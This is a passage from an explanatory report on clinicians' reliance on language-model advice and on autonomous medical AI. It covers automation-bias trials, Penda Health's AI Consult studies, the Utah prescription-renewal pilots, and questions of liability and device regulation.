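These averages understate the effect of the flawed advice, because the second group also received good advice on three cases. If they did as well as the first group on those, the flawed advice lowered their scores by about 23 points on each of the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it doesn't show that the training was useless.

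*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) tested a remedy on 72 doctors with AI training. All had access to ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, again with serious errors planted in three. Half also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is on benchmarks, along with a traffic-light signal for each case based on ratings from three other kinds of AI model. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half's. The benefit may be smaller in practice, because other models can often spot an error that a researcher has planted but are less likely to spot errors that different models tend to share.

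Doctors and software can share errors too. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, when the AI was wrong, doctors made the same wrong diagnosis in 56.9% of consultations if they saw its suggestion and 40.4% if they did not. The difference could be due to chance (P = 0.09), but even the lower figure is a problem for supervision, because a reviewer is unlikely to catch a mistake she would have made herself.

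Some clinicians resist bad advice better than others. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study made up mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations even though they trusted them less. The paper contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in another study, who relied little on AI and followed its correct advice more than its incorrect advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, also found that experts and people confident in their own judgement were harder to mislead. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from AI.

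### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on software may become worse at working without it. Sánchez found only one study that tested this directly. Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to flag growths during colonoscopy. They compared procedures done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

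The doctors may have grown used to waiting for a prompt. But the patients may also have differed, for instance if doctors had begun to save the software for people more likely to have growths. Three months is too short to show whether any loss of skill lasts.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Some of the largest studies of clinicians working with a language model took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's supervised internship. Penda's AI Consult tool sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit. It returns a green tick, a yellow bell that the officer can ignore, or a red warning that she must acknowledge before continuing. The tool checks the officer's work, but she makes every decision, so she still has to tell good advice from bad.

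*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. Many of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, but independent doctors rated the notes. These doctors found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool, which is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. The effect on patients was much less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

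Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 103 officers and 9,691 patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Reviewers again preferred the notes written with AI, and the odds that they judged a diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the results showed a possible benefit from AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or were admitted to hospital. Detecting a modest effect on such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

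An effect too small for the trial to detect could still matter greatly to one family. Njeri, a clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have missed a child's condition without the tool. "That child would have just gone home," she said. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct measure of how often clinicians stop bad advice. Doctors reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 that used an earlier version of the tool, and found that it had given actively harmful advice in 115. In 67 of those visits the advice appeared in the officer's final notes, so officers kept it out in the other 48, or 42%. In the previous section's worked example, catching 42% of errors instead of 80% would leave about 15 injuries a day instead of 5. The doctors also found 118 visits in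 which the officer's first notes contained a risk that the revised notes removed completely, so the tool probably prevented more harm than it introduced.

Penda's own team had earlier checked 100 random visits with this version and found no harmful advice. If 7.8% of visits contained harmful advice, the chance of finding none in 100 would be less than one in a thousand. Either the two groups of reviewers must have applied different standards, or the tool or its use must have changed between the reviews.

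In the randomised trial, experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. They rated 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's response was unjustified in 716 cases, and at least 634 of those involved advice they had rated safe. Officers therefore failed to fully follow good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. They may sometimes have had reasons not recorded in the notes, such as a patient who could not pay for a test.

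In the first study, the share of AI-group visits that triggered a red warning at the outset also fell, from 45% to 35%. The officers may have become better clinicians, the opposite of the Polish result, or they may have learned what to write to avoid a warning.

### Judging the patient or the paperwork

The doctors who judged the care in the Penda studies read the notes but did not meet the patients, so a tool that improves the notes can make the care look better than it was. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers saw 660 patients, wrote a plan for each, received a language model's comments and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient. For most patients, the doctor later compared the two plans without being told which had come first.

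The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the tool had helped them give better care in 95% of visits. But the doctors who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones, a difference well within chance. University doctors who had only the records also compared the plans for 59 patients, chosen mainly because the plans looked harmful or had changed a lot. These doctors found errors in 63% of the originals and 48% of the revisions.

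| Study | Result judged from records | Result judged from patients |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | No significant difference in how many felt better |
| Agweyu and colleagues (trial) | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high | No significant difference in treatment failure |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Plans with errors down from 63% to 48% (59 selected patients) | Plans with errors down from 64% to 63%, according to doctors who had examined the patients |

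The university doctors had more training, so they may have recognised benefits of the tool that the clinic doctors missed, especially in treating high blood pressure. But the laboratory results provided little evidence in the tool's favour. It led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and only one of each was positive.

The health workers were also poor at sorting the advice. By Abaluck and colleagues' figures, they followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plan closer to the doctor's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. The doctor's plan isn't always right, but such similar rates suggest that the health workers barely filtered the advice. More experienced clinicians would probably do better, but they may have less to gain. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, AI suggestions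 helped less experienced doctors and made no difference to specialists. The clinicians who most need the advice may therefore be the least able to judge it.

### When review works

The best results come from tasks in which the clinician can quickly check the machine against what she can see. Sánchez describes MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial of 105,934 women. Radiologists who used AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, against 1.76), so the lighter workload did not lead to more missed cancers. In a trial of colonoscopy software, the software raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma from 40% to 55%.

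A radiologist has the same image as the software and can look at the spot it marked. A doctor who reviews a chatbot's diagnosis may have only the chatbot's summary, and checking the diagnosis properly means repeating most of the work. If the patient never mentioned a skipped insulin injection, it won't be in the summary. The reviewer needs independent information, which may mean speaking to the patient. Forming an opinion before looking at the machine's also helps. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites preliminary evidence that people who decide first are less likely to follow wrong advice.

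Careful review can remove many errors, but it takes time. According to *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. In a simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Omissions are especially hard to catch because the clinician has to notice something that isn't on the page.

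The reviewer also needs the authority to overrule the machine and a practical chance to do so. Penda found in testing that warnings that appeared as the patient was leaving for the pharmacy or laboratory often came too late. The officer had already explained the plan and felt uncomfortable taking it back, so Penda moved the warnings earlier. The law may also discourage overruling. Sánchez points out that a doctor could face a claim for following wrong advice or for rejecting correct advice. If a hospital asks for a written reason only when a doctor disagrees with the machine, approving is easier. A relative who supervises a machine at home may have the authority to overrule it but not the training to know when.

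### Three hundred approvals a day

If a doctor has to approve 300 machine-written recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each, with no breaks. If a proper check takes 4.5 minutes, the time it took to edit a draft note, checking all 300 would take 22.5 hours. In eight hours she could check about 107 and would have to approve the other 193 at a glance. If six of the 300 were dangerously wrong, she would properly check only about two of those six, but all 300 would be recorded as approved by a doctor.

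She may also come to see checking as a waste of time under this workload. With six errors in 300, she approves an average of 49 good recommendations for each bad one, and she may never hear what happened to patients when she missed an error. Even feedback might not be enough, since *Doctors vs. Algorithms* found in simplified experiments that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The same pressures could affect any scheme that depends on bulk approval, including physician review of automated prescriptions in Utah if the volume grew large enough.

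Too many false alarms can have a similar effect. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of American hospitals installed before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it across 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not easily discover either figure. Korom and colleagues warn that clinicians may start to ignore AI Consult if it raises too many concerns.

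Reviewing clinicians sometimes discard or rewrite most of what the machine produces. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians in a Dutch-speaking setting sent 919 messages to patients over 16 weeks. For 42% of the messages, they started from a blank reply instead of the AI's draft. When they did start from the draft, they usually kept 10% or less of its text. But each clinician sent only about one message every two weeks on average, so the study can't show what would happen at 300 a day.

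### Would the machine do better alone?

The strongest evidence for removing the reviewer comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). Fifty American doctors, half of them with access to GPT-4, worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If a machine reasons better than a reviewer who can't tell which of its answers are wrong, the reviewer's corrections may do more harm than good.

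A clinician's review improves accuracy only if she corrects more wrong answers than she spoils right ones. Let *a* be the share of the machine's answers that are right, *c* the share of wrong answers that she corrects, and *s* the share of right answers that she changes to wrong ones. After review, the share of right answers is *a* − *as* + (1 − *a*)*c*, which is higher than *a* only if *c*/*s* is greater than *a*/(1 − *a*). This threshold rises with the machine's accuracy, so a more accurate machine is harder for a reviewer to improve. When the machine is right 70% of the time, she must correct wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate at which she spoils right ones. At 92% the ratio must exceed 11.5, and at 99% it must exceed 99. A reviewer who corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils only 5% of the right ones would lower accuracy from 92% to 91.4%.

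This argument is sound if all errors count equally, but some do more harm than others. In 1,000 cases, that reviewer would make 46 right answers wrong and correct 40 wrong ones. If most of the 46 led to an unnecessary blood test and a few of the 40 were missed heart attacks, patients would be better off with the review. A reviewer who intervenes only when the danger is serious could lower the machine's average accuracy and still save lives.

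The Nigerian data offer a partial test. If the health workers had adopted every recommendation, their plans would have moved closer to the doctor's by a net 0.66 changes per patient. The recommendations they chose to adopt moved the plans only 0.30 closer, so by this measure they lost more than half of the potential benefit. But most of that potential benefit came from general advice and from what they recorded about the patient. For prescriptions and laboratory tests, adopting every recommendation would have moved the plans slightly further from the doctor's (by 0.06 changes per patient), whereas the health workers' choices moved them slightly closer (by 0.06). Review therefore seems to have helped a little with prescriptions and tests, where bad advice could do the most direct harm.

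GPT-4's 92% is also a score for written reasoning on six cases, not the share of patients it would diagnose correctly. The real-world trials, MASAI and Penda, don't settle the question either, because neither had a group in which the software made the final decision alone.

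## Where may machines already diagnose or prescribe alone, and how has it gone?

A few machines already make medical decisions without a clinician, but each does only one narrow task. In the United States, LumineticsCore decides whether a person with diabetes needs to see an eye specialist. In Europe, ChestLink is allowed to issue reports on normal chest X-rays. Utah is testing software that renews prescriptions. In the latest public accounts, doctors were still approving every renewal, though news reports often call the system autonomous.

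### LumineticsCore

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and patients may notice nothing until their sight is at risk. Guidelines therefore recommend regular eye examinations, but many people miss them. LumineticsCore, first sold as IDx-DR, lets ordinary clinics do the examination. Staff photograph both eyes, and the software checks the images for more than mild disease. Patients who have it are told to see a specialist, and the rest are told to repeat the test in 12 months. If the photographs are poor, staff are prompted to retake them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. If the software still can't read them, the patient goes to a specialist.

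The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the system in April 2018 for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of more than mild retinal disease. Abràmoff and colleagues published the trial behind that decision the same year. They recruited 900 people at ten primary care clinics, where the staff who took the photographs had no experience of eye imaging. Experts at a separate laboratory graded a fuller set of images to establish the correct diagnoses. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the system detected it in 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After adjustment for how the trial recruited patients, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% set in advance.

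The system wrongly told 25 people with diabetic eye disease, one in eight of those who had it, to come back in a year. Missing that share of heart attacks would be alarming, but diabetic eye disease usually worsens over years, so the next annual test may catch it in time. The 65 false alarms led only to a specialist's examination, which most of these patients were supposed to have anyway.

Later studies have measured access more than accuracy. The ACCESS trial, which Wolf, Channa and colleagues published in 2024, involved 164 patients aged 8 to 21, most of them too young for the FDA's original authorisation. All those offered the test at their diabetes clinic completed it, while 22% of those referred to an eye specialist in the usual way completed an exam. Testing at the clinic therefore reached patients whom the usual referrals missed, but only 64% of those the software flagged went on to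 get the specialist follow-up they needed.

Saenz and colleagues note that Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, agreed to pay for such tests in 2020, and that the American Diabetes Association included them in its standards of care. (Saenz's co-author Michael Abràmoff founded the company that makes LumineticsCore.) But use has grown slowly. Wu and colleagues searched a large set of American insurance claims up to mid-2023 and found only about 15,000 for autonomous eye tests of this kind.

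### ChestLink

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the final report on a chest X-ray when it classifies the image as normal with high confidence. No radiologist reads those images. All other X-rays go to a radiologist. ChestLink received its European safety mark in 2022, in the second-highest of four risk classes.

European law did not require Oxipit to publish a trial before selling ChestLink. The company cited pilots at several sites, in which it said the software had processed more than 500,000 X-rays without a clinically relevant error. The best public test came a year later, when Plesner and colleagues in Denmark (2023) ran ChestLink on the X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals and compared its answers with those of specialist chest radiologists.

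ChestLink flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and 616 of the 617 with a critical finding. It was confident enough to clear only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, a specificity of 28%. It would therefore have reported 130 X-rays alone, including the ten abnormal ones it missed (one in 13). The hospitals' original reports had mentioned abnormalities in only 72% of the abnormal X-rays, but radiologists often leave out old or trivial findings when they write to a colleague, so the comparison is unfair to them.

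The Danish team used old images, so no patient's care depended on the result. Much less is public about how patients have fared when ChestLink's report was the only one. In the Danish sample, automation would have spared radiologists only 8.5% of the X-rays. That share would probably be larger in general practice, where more X-rays are normal.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to temporarily waive state rules for companies that want to test AI. In January 2026 the office began a pilot with Doctronic, a company that offers a free health chatbot and paid video visits with doctors. Doctronic's system renews prescriptions for about 190 drugs. A clinician has already diagnosed the illness and chosen the drug, but renewal is still a treatment decision that requires judging whether the drug remains safe and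 useful.

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network that records which drugs pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working and what else the patient takes. It also asks about side effects, allergies, new illnesses and any blood tests that are due. If everything fits the guidelines, it approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. It passes the case to a doctor if the answers conflict or the case is complex, and the patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point.

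The system may not start a drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, such as opioids. It also may not renew injections or short courses of antibiotics, according to a later state memo. After a limited number of renewals, patients must see a clinician, in person or by video.

The agreement relaxes supervision in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews each one afterwards. After that, doctors review between 5% and 10% of renewals once a month. The second stage is already autonomous in the sense used here, because the patient may have the pills before a doctor looks at the case. In the third, a doctor may review the decision only after the patient has finished a 30-day supply, or may never review it.

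Supporters point to the harm from missed medication. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their drugs, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription. The 30% includes people who can't afford the drug as well as those who have run out of renewals, and faster approval helps only the second group. Still, a person who runs out of blood pressure tablets and can't see a doctor for weeks is at risk. Utah also has a precedent, since its pharmacists may already dispense an emergency supply of many drugs without asking the prescriber.

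#### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. In its letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice side effects and new drug interactions, and that without this review patients may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. Alan Smith, the board's chair, gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as saying that he often finds a patient's medical situation has changed after six months.

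The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They also suggested that the board had broken the rules on open meetings by agreeing on its letter in private. The board is only advisory, so it could not stop the pilot. It has since formed a joint working group with the AI office.

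The state's answer was sound for the first stage, when a doctor sees each case, but it doesn't address the later stages, which are the purpose of the pilot. The American College of Physicians (2026) made that point in June, when it urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independent evidence that they are safe.

#### The five-month results

In May, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. Some accounts say doctors agreed with the AI 91% of the time, and others say 97%. Both figures cover only the cases in which the AI recommended a renewal, but they count agreement differently. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both give the percentages from the state's data sheet, but not the number of cases. The table applies these percentages to 1,000 hypothetical requests.

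| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal (72%) | 720 |
| – first doctor agreed (91% of these) | 655 |
| – first doctor wanted more information, second doctor approved | 43 |
| – neither doctor approved | 22 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor (28%) | 280 |
| – doctor thought this appropriate (69% of these) | 193 |
| – doctor thought this too cautious (31% of these) | 87 |

The 97% counts a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it. A second doctor reviewed only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate. Reviewing the 655 approvals again might have revealed some doubtful ones too. The 91% is therefore the better measure of how often a single doctor agrees with the machine. The other 9% of renewals were not necessarily dangerous, since the first doctor had only asked for more information, such as a laboratory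 result.

Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors and judged each case from the information the AI had collected. They would probably miss an ulcer the patient forgot to mention. The state has started an independent review, which could help if its reviewers speak to patients or check their medical records.

A third figure, 99%, predates the pilot. State officials have said that Doctronic's recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, though critics object that the finding was not peer-reviewed, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). The figure appears to come from a study in which Doctronic's founders and colleagues compared the AI with clinicians on 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of visits, but its leading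 diagnosis matched in only 81%. Neither number measures how well the system renews prescriptions for long-term illness.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no reports of serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. Doctronic's own analyses, which used a published rating scale, rated the risk from disagreements between the AI and doctors as moderate at most. These findings are reassuring but limited. Even if none of 250 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 80. Doctors were also approving each renewal, so the record reflects the AI and the doctors together. Outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to mislead the system, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

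The office had no firm evidence of benefit at that point either, because it had left most measurements of benefit for later stages. Zach Boyd, its director, has said the system is too cautious. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, says the company can tune it to approve more. That would help the 87 patients in the table, but the system could also approve some of the 193 whose cases needed a doctor. The agreement rate from the cautious version therefore wouldn't apply to the new one.

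#### The dispute over health records

Surescripts can confirm that a patient has been collecting a blood pressure drug, but it doesn't reliably show that her kidneys have begun to fail or that a hospital told her last week to stop taking it. Critics therefore want Doctronic to check the patient's full medical record before each renewal.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers three options. The state could require Doctronic to obtain the record or, failing that, to give the patient a free video visit. It could require Doctronic only to recommend these steps and to note why a patient declined. Or it could leave the pilot unchanged. The office preferred the second option because it thought the first would shut out people without a regular doctor, who may gain most from the service and who make up about 22% of adults in Utah by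 one estimate. It added that emergency doctors, pharmacists and video clinics often prescribe or dispense without the full record.

The comparison with other services has merit, but the office itself identified the main flaw in it. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Doctronic's system has neither advantage. It also handles long-term illness, where old test results and gradual changes matter most.

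The office also argues in the memo, less convincingly, that the full record adds little because the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list in the agreement includes three drugs that doctors normally monitor with blood tests: levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid, metformin for diabetes, and spironolactone, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels. The office itself describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin in the same memo. The list also includes donepezil and memantine, which treat dementia, so some of the intended patients may not be able to answer the system's questions reliably.

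The office did propose tighter rules for the riskiest drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. The system would have to ask about bleeding, recent painkiller use and planned operations before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, or clopidogrel, which prevents clots in a different way. Any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. Patients would also need up-to-date laboratory results and a doctor's visit at about 90 days. These rules would meet much of Smith's objection about ulcers if patients notice and report signs of bleeding.

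Even a full record wouldn't replace a visit. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, points out that doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to bring patients in and check on other problems. Patients who can renew from home lose that prompt to see a doctor unless the limit on renewals provides one.

#### More companies, and whether anyone still reviews each case

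Other companies have since joined. Axios reported in April that Utah was also waiving licensing rules for some dental diagnoses and for a youth therapy programme in schools. Legion Health, a psychiatric care company, has its own agreement to renew prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's system must pass a patient to a human immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a pregnancy.

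Nolla Health went further in September 2026 with a pilot in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. Its app uses photographs of the face and structured questions, and can choose only from pre-approved treatments. It accepts only adults, and doesn't treat severe acne or offer pills. Because no clinician has seen the patient first, the software has to diagnose the acne as well as choose the treatment. Nolla says clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

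Utah has approved two more pilots, but neither had begun by early October. August AI would renew routine prescriptions, and Expect Fitness would design pelvic floor exercises for women. The state has also brought in outside evaluators, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026). This addresses an early complaint that nobody independent would assess the results.

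| Company | Doctor reviews every case first | Doctor reviews every case afterwards | Final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals, monthly |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample, monthly |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | 500 patients, daily | Sample, weekly |

Legion must agree with doctors more than 98% of the time in its first stage and more than 99% in its second. Doctronic's 91% would miss the first threshold, as would its 97%, if Utah counted agreement the same way for both. The state has promised that Doctronic will have to show consistent safety before it moves on, but its published agreement with the company sets no minimum score.

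There is no public evidence that any of these companies has yet issued a prescription without a doctor's prior approval. Doctronic was still in its first stage seven months into the pilot, around August 2026, and Nolla started its own in the autumn. That could change quickly and with little publicity, since Nolla needs only 100 patients to finish its first stage. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will sample 10% of cases in its next stage, but the agreement requires a doctor to review all of them.

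### How these systems differ from a general chatbot

The table compares the systems with a general chatbot in home use.

| | LumineticsCore | ChestLink | Doctronic's renewals | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One disease | Is this X-ray normal? | About 190 existing prescriptions | Any question |
| Input | Photographs that the software checks for quality | Standard X-ray from a hospital or clinic | Patient's answers, pill bottle, dispensing record | Whatever the user types or uploads |
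| If unsure | Specialist examines the patient | Radiologist reads the image | Company's doctor takes over | Message tells the user to seek care |
| Monitoring | Maker's duties under device law | Maker's duties under device law | Monthly reports to the state, case reviews | Left mostly to the developer |

The other safeguards are possible because the task is narrow. When a product answers only one question, the company can collect thousands of cases with known answers, measure the error rate before anyone relies on the product, and specify which photographs are good enough to use. Nobody can do the same for every question a person might ask a chatbot, so LumineticsCore's success is little evidence that a chatbot can work safely alone.

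ChestLink and chatbots differ just as much in how they refer cases to a human. When ChestLink is unsure, a radiologist reads an X-ray that she would have read anyway, so the software can be extremely cautious. A chatbot with ChestLink's specificity of 28% would be useless. If 10,000 people consulted it and 1% were seriously ill, it would send more than 7,000 healthy people to a doctor. To be useful, a chatbot has to reassure far more people than ChestLink does, and with much poorer information.

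Doctronic's system falls between the two. Its list of drugs is fixed and a doctor is available, but most of its information comes from the patient's own account, as with a chatbot. It is the closest test so far of whether a conversation can safely replace a clinician's judgement, although the full test will begin only when doctors stop approving each case first.

### Who is liable when no clinician decides?

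Ordinary malpractice law still applies to a doctor who uses AI. Saenz and colleagues describe an analysis by legal scholars in which a doctor whose patient is harmed risks liability only if she rejected correct advice that matched standard care or followed wrong advice that departed from it. In an experiment, people acting as jurors were often lenient towards a doctor who had followed such wrong advice, so following the machine may be her safest course.

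If no clinician makes the decision, a court has no doctor's choice to judge, so a harmed patient would mainly sue the developer. She could argue negligence, for example because the company tested its software on the data used to train it. She could also argue that the software was a defective product, which may not require proof of carelessness. American courts have not settled whether a chatbot's advice counts as a product. A clinic that installed the machine might also be liable if it ignored the instructions or used the machine on the wrong patients.

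The maker of LumineticsCore has said it carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for the system's performance. Doctronic also says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, but its terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Utah's AI office objected that the company was in effect exercising clinical judgement, and proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for prescription renewals.

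Suppose the system renews a blood thinner for a man who has developed an ulcer, and he bleeds. In the first stage, he could sue the doctor who approved the renewal. In the last stage, the prescription may still carry the name of a doctor who never saw the case, and Utah has promised not to discipline her for that alone. The agreement preserves his right to sue, so he could sue the company, but he might first have to persuade a court to disregard the company's terms. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, said that courts have not worked out who is responsible, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

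*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that doctors' organisations urged the FDA in October 2026 to make technology companies responsible for medical devices built on generative AI. Doctors have an obvious interest in this, but their organisations also have a good argument, because only the developer can test the software thoroughly or correct it.

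### When American law treats software as a medical device

Under the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The same program can therefore be a device or not depending on what its maker claims. LumineticsCore is a device because its maker sells it to detect a disease. OpenAI's terms disclaim any intention to diagnose or treat, which helps keep ChatGPT outside the definition. The FDA can also consider advertising and other evidence of what a company intends, so a disclaimer doesn't guarantee that a product falls outside the definition.

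Congress exempted some software in 2016, including programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle. It also exempted certain programs that advise health professionals, if the professional can check the reasoning and doesn't have to rely on the program. Software that analyses medical images or advises patients doesn't qualify for this second exemption, so the law is stricter on paper when no clinician is involved. But regulators may never apply that test to a chatbot whose maker claims no medical purpose, even if millions of people use it to decide whether to see a doctor. The FDA's 2026 discussion paper on generative AI reopens the question.

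Utah can waive its own laws for its pilots, but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is a device that needed the FDA's permission, and whether only a licensed human may prescribe the treatment. Utah and Doctronic maintain that prescribing is part of medical practice, which states regulate. A bill in Congress would let AI prescribe with a state's approval, and Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, considers the law at best unsettled until something like it passes. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That lets the pilots continue, but the FDA's inaction doesn't make the products lawful or show that they are safe.

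### Is a chatbot practising medicine without a licence?

State laws generally forbid diagnosing or treating patients without a licence, and some critics argue that AI companies do this. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter about drug safety, objects that Doctronic's software is not a physician and that calling it an "AI doctor" misleads people.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic lends some support to the argument. The state promised not to enforce its rules against unlawful conduct, which cover unlicensed practice, when Doctronic's system renews prescriptions. It would have had little reason to promise this if renewal by software were clearly legal. The promise covers only renewals, so Doctronic's free chatbot, which discusses what may be wrong with a user, has no such protection.

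The argument is weaker against a chatbot that only gives advice. American law strongly protects the publication of general information, and nobody thinks the publisher of a medical encyclopaedia needs a licence. But a chatbot, unlike an encyclopaedia, can ask a man how long his pain has lasted and then tell him that he can wait until Monday. The more an answer depends on one person's symptoms, the more it resembles a consultation. A court would still have to decide whether laws written for people apply to a company whose software produces the answer.

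California has taken a narrower approach, barring AI products since January 2026 from implying that they hold a health professional's licence. But a chatbot that tells users it isn't a doctor can still give dangerous advice.

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes licensing AI itself, with common standards for deciding when a system is ready to practise. Licensing doctors relies on their being much the same a month after they pass the examination, but a company can replace its model overnight. Mello worries about a related problem, "scope creep", in which a company changes a tool substantially after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again. A licence for AI would have to apply to a particular version and a particular task, much like the FDA's authorisation of LumineticsCore.

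### European law

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation applies also depends on the purpose the manufacturer states. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices before sale. The risk class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause, and the highest class covers decisions that could lead to death or irreversible damage. A chatbot sold as a general assistant can fall outside these rules for the same reason as in the United States.

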